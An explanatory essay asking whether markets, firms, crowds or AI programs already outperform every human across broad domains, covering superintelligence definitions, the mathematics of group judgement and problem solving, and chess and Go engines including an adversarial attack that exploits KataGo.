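# Does any existing system outperform every human across many domains?

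## What it means to outperform every human in a broad domain

Stockfish, a free chess program, beats every human player at chess but can do nothing else. An aircraft maker designs airliners that no single engineer could design, but it needs thousands of employees to do so. Each is in some sense better than any human, but it is less clear that either is a superintelligence, which usually means an intellect far above the human level in nearly every field. Candidates for so broad an advantage include markets, firms, scientific communities and general-purpose AI models (single trained models that people can apply to many kinds of task). If something with that advantage already exists, people have lived alongside it and can study it. Otherwise, the claim that engineers could build one has to rest on other evidence.

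Whether a system counts as outperforming every human in a broad domain depends on whom it has to beat, on how many kinds of task, with what resources on each side, and whether it must choose actions or only supply estimates. People often leave these choices unstated.

### Four choices behind the comparison

A system is superhuman at a task only if it does the task better than the best individual human. Beating the average person, or even the average professional, is a lower bar. Suppose a program reads chest X-rays better than three radiologists in four. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so the program outperforms more than 99% of humanity, but many radiologists still do the job better. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the median human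 level on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that exceeds large groups of human experts in virtually every domain of human activity. The level of the best individual human falls somewhere between the two.

Breadth is the range of different kinds of task over which a system keeps its advantage. Let s(t) be the system's score on task t and hᵢ(t) the score of person i. The strong claim about breadth is that, for most tasks, the system beats everybody (s(t) > maxᵢ hᵢ(t) for most t). The weak claim is that, for each person i, the system beats that person at most tasks (s(t) > hᵢ(t) for most t). Only the strong claim makes a system superhuman over a broad domain. Suppose there are a hundred tasks and a hundred specialists, each the world's best at a different task and ordinary at the rest. A system that comes a close second to the champion in every task beats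 each specialist at the other ninety-nine, but it isn't superhuman at any task. Genewein and colleagues allow that a system at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, lying between their AGI and their ASI.

Neither claim means much without a fixed list of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes this objection to the phrase "human-level intelligence", arguing that there is no canonical set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities into one measure, and no fixed budget of resources. Human ability is also uneven, since people fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one formal answer in 2007, a score that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler ones more weight. Genewein and colleagues use the score to give their terms some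 grounding, but say they do not mean it literally. The objection is much weaker against a list of the kinds of task at which a system beats the best human than against a single score for intelligence.

Unequal resources can determine the result of a comparison. A single engineer has far less working time than a firm that employs thousands. Differences in access to books, computers and money raise the same difficulty. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who introduced the "Levels of AGI" scale in *Position*, leave open whether the humans in a test may use tools, including AI tools. They give the example of a self-driving car. Drivers already have electronic assistance, so comparing the car with an unassisted driver would tell us little about whether it is safe enough.

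The human baseline also depends on the tools people have. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, humans could reach superintelligent performance on any task by first building a superintelligence and then letting it do the work. They therefore fix the baseline at tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform this group, and it should also finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They considered counting a system as ASI once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves the result, but set this test aside, partly because it might set the bar much higher and partly because it invites the mistaken conclusion that people would then have no role at all.

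The remaining choice concerns what the system produces, such as an estimate or a decision. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and observers can read the price as a probability. The price may be an excellent estimate of a candidate's chance of winning an election, but it does not show where the candidate should campaign. To choose an action, somebody has to think up the options, compare them and commit to one.

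### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious.

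Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. He granted that they can do things no individual can, but said that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A company can converse through an employee, but only about as well as that employee, so it matches an individual without outperforming one. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book, gives a similar example about Target, the American retail chain. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react as fast as any other person, but whatever extra intelligence the company has went into its procedures and incentives, perhaps months or years earlier.

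That later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes three forms.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example, reproduced on organism.earth, is an emulation (a working computer copy of a brain) that runs ten thousand times faster than the original brain. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, since five years of work at that speed would take a little over four hours.

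A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better. It does best on decomposable tasks, which split into parts that different people can do at the same time. AISafety.info's introductory article *are corporations superintelligent* gives corporations as the nearest existing example, since they can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of employees could program an operating system in one minute, because that task is largely serial. Its steps depend on one another, so adding people does little to speed it up.

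A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far more intelligent, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals. AISafety.info compares Einstein with ten thousand average physicists, who would probably have failed to invent general relativity by working together. This comparison illustrates the concept well enough, but nobody can test it, so it is not evidence about what groups can do.

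The forms of superintelligence differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, the tasks each can do as it stands. He thinks their indirect reach is the same, because any one of them could eventually create the others. *Superintelligence 5* also suggests that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well, since it needs no division of labour and has less communication overhead. A group whose members have different knowledge and approaches seems to be an exception, though one fast mind could in principle take up those approaches one after another.

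Humanity as a whole cannot currently be a collective superintelligence on Bostrom's definition. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, a short encyclopedia-style entry, he requires such a system to vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Present civilisation is itself a current cognitive system, so it cannot meet this condition. Bostrom ties the threshold to the early twenty-first century and remarks that, relative to a Pleistocene baseline, today's humanity might be approaching superintelligence.

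One participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion found this strange, because if something special happens when a machine reaches a certain level of intelligence, we should at first expect something similar when an organisation reaches it, so the level should be the same for both. Another replied that Bostrom's real concern is something outside humanity that could outperform all of humanity. On this view, Wal-Mart and South Korea are more general and better able to achieve their goals than any living person, but they are unlikely to leave all their rivals permanently behind. The reply explains why Bostrom excludes civilisation, but he excludes it by definition, which leaves open whether civilisation, or a firm within it, outperforms the best individuals.

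### Efficiency, for estimates and for actions

A system can win every contest and still make errors that a bystander could predict. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed calling a system "efficient" relative to a person in a given domain if it makes no errors there that the person could systematically predict.

A system's estimates are epistemically efficient relative to a person if the person's best forecast of their error is zero. Formally, E[x̂ − x | I] = 0, where x is the true value, x̂ is the system's estimate and I is everything the person knows. The estimates can still be wrong. A superintelligence need not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but nobody should expect it to guess 10% too high, because the system could also use any reasoning that revealed the overestimate, and would correct for it. Large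 companies' share prices are an everyday example. They can be badly wrong, and they sometimes crash, but Yudkowsky thinks anyone who claims to reliably and repeatedly predict 10% moves over the next month is mistaken.

A system is instrumentally efficient relative to a person if its strategy achieves the system's own goals at least as well as the best strategy the person can think of. For most people, a chess program on a phone meets this condition. If the program gives away a bishop, an ordinary player should conclude that the sacrifice works or that the move he expected was worse than it looked. Yudkowsky limits the example to ordinary players. A grandmaster with hours to study the position might be right to call a move a mistake.

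He also denies that markets have an instrumental counterpart. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a well-traded market that would design a nuclear plant so well that any engineer claiming to have a better plan is probably wrong.

A system can be efficient or superhuman without being both. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe is efficient relative to everyone, but it is not superhuman because any careful adult can draw with it. A forecasting system might be more accurate on average than every human forecaster and still have a bias that an outsider can name beforehand, which would make it superhuman but not efficient.

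In a comment beneath the Arbital entry, a critic objected that efficiency is too strong a standard to be very useful. The critic said that most arguments about powerful AI concern systems that are smarter than people in some ways, and that neither the danger nor the economic value changes abruptly once a system is smarter in every way. On this view, efficiency would be enough to produce many interesting effects, but almost none of them would require it. The reply was that enough cognitive power would plausibly lead to efficiency, and that efficiency separates a true superintelligence from weaker things such as corporations. The critic seems right that the standard is too strong, because an outsider who spots one mistake in a company's strategy has shown that the company is not efficient relative to him, but has not come close to showing that he could do the company's work.

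### Performance and generality as a grid

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems by both performance and generality. Stockfish and a general superintelligence therefore belong in different categories, although both outperform all humans at what they do.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
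|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none stated | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | not yet achieved |
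| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | artificial superintelligence: not yet achieved |

The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with adults who are literate and fluent in it. A general system's rating is the minimum it reaches over most tasks, and it may do far better on some. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, is in the bottom row because it does that one task better than the world's top scientists. The placements in the general column date from 2023 and no longer describe current models. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues called current models superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to count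 as AGI.

Generality comes in degrees, but the grid has only two columns for it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose graded levels instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such schemes, they object that the grid treats generality as either present or absent, and they base their five levels on the number and diversity of tasks that a system masters. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks a general system must master and what share of them. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are not consistent across all tasks either.

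The grid also has no proper place for an aggregate system, such as a crowd, a market, a firm or a science, whose output many people produce together. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, is in the "No AI" row, which is defined by the absence of AI and not by a standard of performance. An aircraft maker would have to go in the same row, however good its aircraft are. Yet the grid's two axes apply equally well to organisations and software.

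### Four questions for any candidate

The same four questions apply to a chess engine, a stock market, a company, a scientific field or a language model, once the resources on each side are stated.

1. Does it beat the best individual at the task, and not merely the average person or the average expert?
2. Over how many kinds of task does it keep that advantage?
3. Does it choose actions, or does it only give estimates that someone else must act on?
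4. Can an individual foresee its mistakes, and if so, does that take a specialist or would any attentive outsider do?

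## When a group can beat its best member, in theory

A crowd, a market or a firm consists of people, so the best person at a task may be one of its own members. In theory, the group can still outperform that person because its members' errors cancel out, because they have different skills, or because they can work on different parts of the task at once. Each of these depends on conditions that real groups often fail to meet.

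### Majority votes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied groups that decide by majority vote between two answers, such as "guilty" and "innocent", one of which is correct. Suppose every voter has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and the voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right doesn't change the probability that the others are. Condorcet's jury theorem states that a larger group is then more likely to choose the right answer (counting only odd sizes, to rule out ties), and that this probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

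If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because the share of correct votes in a group that large stays close to 60% and rarely falls below half.

These voters are equally able, so their best member is no better than the average one. If a 90% expert joins two 60% voters and all three votes count equally, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, less often than the expert alone. About forty independent 60% voters are needed to match her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), unequal competence is the main threat to the claim that larger groups are more reliable, because new members who are much worse than the existing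 ones can make the majority less accurate. A group could give its expert's vote more weight if it knew who she was, but groups often don't know this.

Independence is also hard to secure. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying one another, but they have all heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar will mislead most of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jurors' votes are plausibly independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences several of them, including the witness's lie, but then we can no longer assume that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong.

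Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for misleading cases. It requires only that questions on which voters are, for example, 70% accurate be at least as common as questions on which they are 30% accurate. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy can rise only to the share of questions on which voters are right more than half the time, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time.

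Suppose each voter has a 70% chance of being right on seven questions in ten and a 30% chance on the other three, for an overall accuracy of 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A majority vote of 101 such voters is almost always right on the seven easy questions and almost always wrong on the three misleading ones, so it is right 70% of the time. Putting 58% into Condorcet's original theorem would give about 95%. Another million voters would not help, because adding voters removes the errors peculiar to individuals but makes the shared errors more certain. An expert who is right 90% of the time therefore beats the crowd at any size.

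The theorem also applies only once someone has narrowed the problem to two answers, one of which is correct by a standard that does not depend on the vote. A jury that almost always chooses correctly between two verdicts may be bad at thinking of a third option.

### Averages of guesses

Many questions call for a number. Let the truth be θ, let the guesses be x₁ to xₙ, and let m be their mean. Each person's error splits into two parts:

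xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − m) + (m − θ)

Square both sides and average over the group. The cross term is 2(m − θ) times the average of (xᵢ − m), which is zero because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

(m − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − m)².

The squared error of the crowd's mean guess equals the average squared error of its members' guesses minus the variance of those guesses. Variance cannot be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. This holds for any set of guesses, even if the members are unskilled or their guesses are not independent.

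A group's mean guess is not guaranteed to beat its best member's. If the truth is 100 and three people guess 110, 120 and 130, their squared errors are 100, 400 and 900, which average about 467. The mean guess is 120, so its squared error is 400, which equals the average error minus the variance of the guesses (about 67). That is lower than the average error but four times the best member's 100. Whenever all the guesses lie on the same side of the truth, the person closest to it does at least as well as the mean.

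A crowd's mean can beat its best member only if the guesses fall on both sides of the true value. If the true value is 100 and the guesses are 80, 110 and 116, the mean is 102, with a squared error of 4, while the best member's squared error is 100.

More disagreement does not necessarily make a crowd more accurate. The identity subtracts the variance of the guesses, but changing one guess alters both terms. If the person who guessed 130 had guessed 160, the variance would have risen from 67 to 467, and the crowd's squared error from 400 to 900. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, calls this identity the "Diversity Prediction Theorem" and points out that ability and diversity do not play symmetric roles in it.

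The best member on a single question may just have been lucky, so it is fairer to compare the group with the person who has the best record over many questions. Suppose ten forecasters make independent errors that average zero. Nine have an expected squared error of 400, and the best has 100. The mean of their ten forecasts then has an expected squared error of (9 × 400 + 100)/100 = 37, so the group beats its best member. If the best forecaster's expected squared error were 25, the group's would be about 36, and she would do better. Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, so if everyone tends to guess 10 too high, the expected squared error of the mean never falls much below 100, however many people join.

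### Different skills

Averaging works by cancelling errors. In problem solving, groups gain in another way, because tools can achieve more in combination than separately. The social scientist Scott Page calls this superadditivity in *Making the Difference*. Romaniega gives a small example with four possible solutions to a problem, in which two of the solvers behave as follows.

| Starting solution | Its value | Where solver 1 ends | Where solver 2 ends |
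|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a |
| b | 0.50 | b | c |
| c | 0.75 | d | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d |

If all four starting points are equally likely, solver 1 alone reaches an average value of 0.75 and solver 2 about 0.69. When they take turns, they always reach d, so the pair averages 1. Starting from a, for example, solver 1 moves to b and gets stuck, solver 2 moves from b to c, and solver 1 then reaches d. A second copy of solver 1 would not have helped, because it would get stuck at the same points as the first.

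Hong and Page (2004) made a much stronger claim, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability", in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagined an employer who tests 1,000 applicants and can hire either twenty of the highest scorers or twenty people at random. They argued that, under certain conditions, the random twenty will do better because the top scorers tend to approach problems in the same way.

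Part of their evidence was a simulation with 2,000 points on a circle, each given a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent searches for high values using a list of three step sizes between 1 and 12. It tries the steps in order, moves whenever one leads to a higher value, and stops when none of the three does. In a group, each agent starts where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve. In one run, the best single agent scored 87.3, while the ten best agents together scored 93.2 and ten random agents together scored 94.7. The worst single agent scored 84.3, so the random group gave up very little individual skill in exchange for its variety.

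Hong and Page also proved a theorem about agents drawn at random from a fixed pool, where the same agent can be drawn more than once. It assumes that no agent ever makes a solution worse, that no agent always finds the best solution, that some agent can improve any solution that isn't the best, and that one agent is better on average than all the rest. Under these assumptions, for some group size, a random group will outperform an equally large group of the best agents from a bigger random sample. Page later wrote that the claim was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true".

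The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails when two solutions have equal value, because agents can then move back and forth between them without improving anything. Ruling out ties repairs it. She illustrated the proof with a pool of six agents, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six agents, who together always find the best solution. If the die is instead rolled 10,000 times and the fifty best agents are kept, they will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best agent, who by assumption sometimes fails. So the theorem compares the entire pool with one member of it. An employer cannot hire fifty copies of an applicant, and fifty people painting a house would divide up the walls, whereas fifty copies of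 an algorithm would all paint the same one. Hong and Page had acknowledged that identical top agents were an artefact of their simplified version, and said that in a more general version the best agents are only similar.

Thompson also criticized the simulation. The theorem does not apply to it, because an agent on the second-highest point can improve only if the highest point is a few steps ahead, and usually it is not. She reproduced the result with steps of up to 20, but argued that randomness caused it, not diversity. When she built groups with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

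Kuehn (2017) replied to Thompson in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calling her criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity. He thought she had misunderstood how social scientists use mathematics, though he valued her discussion of randomness. Singer (2019) also replied, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defending the original explanation and concluding that theorists need to be clearer about how they measure diversity.

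Singer's point about measurement looks right. Hong and Page's score compares two lists position by position, so it rates the steps (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, even though both agents try the same three steps and get stuck at exactly the same points. The number of different steps that a group has among its members is a better guide. Thompson's ten best agents have only 10 of the 20 possible steps among them, while the one set of ten random agents she printed has 19. The random group can therefore stop only at a point higher than 19 of the next 20 points, and the best group at a point higher than 10 of them. The highest of 20 random values between 0 and 100 averages about 95, and the highest of 11 averages about 92, a gap of roughly the size that Hong and Page reported. Variety therefore explains the result, but only the kind of variety that helps with the task.

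The simulation is still weak evidence about teams of people. Its designers limited each agent to three steps. Thompson noted that a single agent who checked every point would always find the maximum, and no group could do better. Romaniega reaches a similar conclusion about the theorem, which he thinks requires solvers who are more able exactly where others fall short. He also shows that ability outweighs diversity under assumptions he considers more realistic, such as a pool without clones. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but the models are not reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

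The weaker claim is enough for a comparison with the best individual. A group of specialists can beat its best member if each knows something the others lack and no one person could learn it all. That is plausible for building an airliner, which takes more expertise than one person can acquire in a lifetime, but much less so for a game that one player can master. Real specialists also have to understand one another, a difficulty that Hong and Page acknowledged leaving out of their model.

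### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how members' contributions combine. His scheme makes it easier to see which tasks a group could do better than its best member.

| Task type | What determines the result | Example | Can the group beat its best member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | the sum of all contributions | shovelling snow | yes |
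| Compensatory | the average of all judgements | estimating a temperature | yes, if errors fall on both sides |
| Disjunctive | one member's answer | solving a riddle | not on any single riddle |
| Conjunctive | the weakest member | climbing while roped together | no |
| Discretionary | whatever combination the members choose | deciding as a committee | depends on the choice |

Steiner treated these results as a group's potential. Its actual productivity is lower, because members coordinate badly or try less hard.

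How well the same group does can depend heavily on the type of task. If the 90% expert and her two 60% colleagues work on riddles whose right answers anyone can recognise, the group fails only when all three fail. It therefore succeeds 98.4% of the time (1 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 79.2% under majority voting. Most of this gain disappears if the members cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. *The more the merrier?*, a study of strategic decisions, reports that large groups may be a poor choice for complex problems in which it is hard to demonstrate that an answer is correct. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared groups whose members work separately and then pick the best answer with groups in which each person builds on the last person's solution. The better method depended on the members' skill and the problem's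 complexity.

Steiner also separated divisible tasks from unitary ones, which offer no useful way to share out the work. Most large projects are a mixture. A formula that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl's work on parallel processors inspired in the 1960s shows how much the mixture matters. If a fraction f of a job divides perfectly and the rest has to happen in sequence, then n equal workers finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

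S(n) = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

Suppose a project would take one person 100 weeks, and 90 weeks of that work can be divided among several people. Ten people would need 10 weeks for the indivisible part and 9 for the rest, so they would finish in 19 weeks rather than 10. A hundred people would need 10.9 weeks. No team could finish in less than 10, because extra workers don't speed up the indivisible part. If only half the work can be divided, even an unlimited workforce can only halve the time.

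A faster worker has no such limit, because she speeds up every part of the job. One person working eleven times as fast as normal would finish the same project in just over nine weeks, sooner than any number of ordinary people could. *Superintelligence 5* compares a faster worker with a group on the task of finding one fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel are only somewhat quicker than one. How much quicker depends on how much their speeds vary and whether they find a clever way to share the search.

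Amdahl's formula overestimates what groups can do because it leaves out the time people spend coordinating. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five people form 10 pairs, fifty form 1,225, and a hundred form 4,950. Suppose that keeping in touch with each colleague takes 1% of a person's working time. In a group of ten, each person loses 9% of their time to nine colleagues, and the group does the work of 9.1 people. Output peaks at about fifty members, who spend almost half their time on communication and together do the work of 25.5 people. In a group of a hundred, each member has 1% of their time left for other work, so the whole group does the work of one person.

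Large organisations need fewer links because they are arranged so that most members never have to talk to each other. If the hundred people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of links drops from 4,950 to 495. But a discovery in one team then reaches a member of another only through two leaders, who may not see why it matters. The arrangement therefore suits work whose parts are largely independent. When every part affects every other, the organisation must either maintain the extra links or accept mistakes where the parts meet.

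### Hiring the best person

An organisation with a task that cannot be divided can still recruit widely and give the job to the most able candidate. This helps, but it cannot make the organisation superhuman, because no candidate can be more able than the best human alive.

Larger pools also bring diminishing gains. If ability followed a bell curve, the best of 100 random people would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of all eight billion about 6.4. Bell curves are unreliable so far from the average, but under any distribution, picking the best person from a pool yields only that person's ability. Ten thousand average physicists include no Einstein, to use AISafety.info's example, and hiring Einstein would raise an institute's best only to Einstein's level.

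Each answer the riddle group gave came from a single member, so the group is not an exception, even though it succeeded more often than its 90% expert. It did better because different members solved different riddles and because it had three attempts at each. With three independent attempts of her own, the expert would succeed 99.9% of the time.

Choosing the best member for each task can still give a group breadth. A firm that employed the world's best specialist in each of a hundred tasks, and assigned each task to its specialist, would have a wider range than any individual, though it would only equal the best human at each task. The same firm might design an airliner that none of its specialists could design alone, because it could combine their work instead of choosing one specialist.

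## Chess and Go as contests against the best humans

Chess is a largely serial task that one gifted person can master. Both computer programs and crowds of amateurs have played its undisputed champions. The programs now win easily. The crowds have usually lost, but in 2025 one crowd drew with Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in the world.

### How Stockfish chooses a move

Stockfish considers each move available to it, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on, and estimates how good the position is at the end of each sequence. It then works backwards, assuming that both players always choose the move that is best for them, and plays the move with the highest score.

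A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, would mean scoring 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. A method called alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer by scoring far fewer positions. Suppose the program has found that one move keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move lets the opponent win a queen. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because they could only make that move look worse. If the program examines moves in the ideal order, it has to score only about 86,000 positions.

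Programmers used to write the scoring rules by hand, assigning points for features such as a rook or a well-protected king. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers introduced a neural network that learns from examples how to score a position. A move changes the place of only one or two pieces, so the program can reuse most of the network's previous calculation, which makes it fast enough for an ordinary processor. The Computer Chess Index (2026), a rating list, puts the first version with the network 90 to 168 points above its predecessor, depending on how much time the programs had.

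### What a rating gap means

Those points are Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to predict results. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. The stronger player's expected score rises to 0.76 with a 200-point rating lead, 0.91 with a 400-point lead, and 0.99 with an 800-point lead. At 800 points, the weaker player can expect to score one point in a hundred games, probably from two draws.

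The record human chess rating is 2882, and Carlsen was rated 2837 when he played the crowd, according to *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (Crowther, 2025). In March 2026 the Computer Chess Index gave Stockfish 18 ratings of 3553, 3627 and 3665 at three time limits, from shortest to longest. Version 19 followed in September, and its developers reported a gain of up to 44 points in tests against version 18.

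A blog essay, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, puts the engine at 3700, more than 800 points above the human record, and infers odds of a hundred to one against Carlsen at his peak. But the two ratings come from different scales. Engines are rated on games against other engines and people on games against other people, and too few serious games connect the two groups to fix the distance between them. Because the rating formula uses only differences, adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. An engine's rating also depends on its hardware and, as the three figures for Stockfish 18 show, on its thinking time.

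The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but nobody doubts that chess engines are stronger than the best humans. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. The engine Komodo, which is weaker than Stockfish, beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, in November 2020 despite starting two pawns down, according to the same essay.

### From one game to several

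Stockfish's developers built it for chess alone. DeepMind, which Google owns, took a more general approach. It trained AlphaGo on positions from tens of thousands of human games, and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned from only the rules and games against itself, and it won 100 games to zero against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero then learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in a similar way.

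AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the game's result. A search uses both to select which lines to explore. The program plays against itself, starting with random moves. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities better match the moves the search selected and its forecasts better match the actual results, which improves the search in later games.

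According to Scientific American's *"Superhuman" AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games*, AlphaZero played about 60 million practice games before a 1,000-game match against the chess program Stockfish. It won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, which is 57% of the points, or an Elo lead of about 52. It also won 91% of its games against the leading shogi program and 61% against its own Go-only predecessor. The training used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. Specialist chess programs soon caught up. In January 2020, Stockfish's developers announced a version 150 Elo points stronger than the one AlphaZero had beaten.

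AlphaZero's learning method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go. AlphaZero is therefore three narrow systems built in the same way. A person who knows chess can apply some of that skill when learning shogi, whereas AlphaZero learned each game starting from random moves.

AlphaZero also used the exact rules to work out where each move led. MuZero, which DeepMind first described in 2019, searches without them. It turns what it observes into an internal representation, predicts how each action will change that representation and what reward will follow, and searches through these predictions. It still receives a list of the legal moves in the current position and, when a game ends, the result. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games, and the same method outscored earlier programs overall on a standard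 set of 57 Atari video games. Unlike a general-purpose AI model, MuZero again needed a separate network for each game.

Many researchers doubted that such methods would work far from games. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) points out that chess and Go players can see the whole board, know exactly what counts as winning, and can practise in a perfect simulation. But Libratus, a poker program that could not see its opponents' cards, had already beaten four professionals in January 2017, finishing $1.7 million ahead after twenty days. StarCraft II, a war game in which most of the map is hidden, was still too hard for programs when the article appeared. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of the game's ranked human players, which is expert but not superhuman.

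The need for a clear goal is harder to avoid. AlphaZero's training counted a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Quanta Magazine contrasts this with a self-driving car, whose designers have to specify how to weigh a prompt arrival against the law and the value of human life. Practice is also much easier in a game. MuZero's designers did not have to write the rules into its search, but it still learned from millions of games in which mistakes did no harm, a kind of practice that surgeons and negotiators don't have.

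### Positions that superhuman programs get wrong

Even at chess, an ordinary player can sometimes see what Stockfish misses. The essay on Stockfish shows a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way to get through. Black can draw by moving the king back and forth, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Stockfish still scores the position as a win for White until it searches deep enough to reach that draw. Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero, does no better on such positions.

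A reader commenting below the essay explained why the problem has lasted. Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it does well in a long series of games between the old and new versions. Blocked positions are rare, so code that recognises them has not added enough strength to justify its complexity. The reader thought it would be easy to make a slightly weaker Stockfish without this fault. The essay's author replied that the problem is more fundamental. Some composed puzzles have solutions a couple of hundred moves long, which a person can see because every move is forced, while an engine gets lost in the side branches.

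Stockfish is therefore superhuman but not efficient in Yudkowsky's sense, since a beginner who sees a blocked position can predict the engine's error. The error does little damage in a real game, because the engine is only scoring a draw as a win. It might steer towards the drawn position when it had a better option, but it does not lose.

In Go, the errors have led programs to lose whole games. Players place stones on a grid and capture groups of them by surrounding them. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program that had learned mainly through self-play and was stronger than any human. Their 2023 paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, reports that the attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Its most successful strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring.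 KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The attacking program otherwise played poorly, and human amateurs beat it easily. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

An amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats almost any amateur who does not know the trick. Elo ratings cannot represent this circle because they give each player a single number. A very high rating shows that a program beats its usual opponents, but a weak opponent could still beat it regularly.

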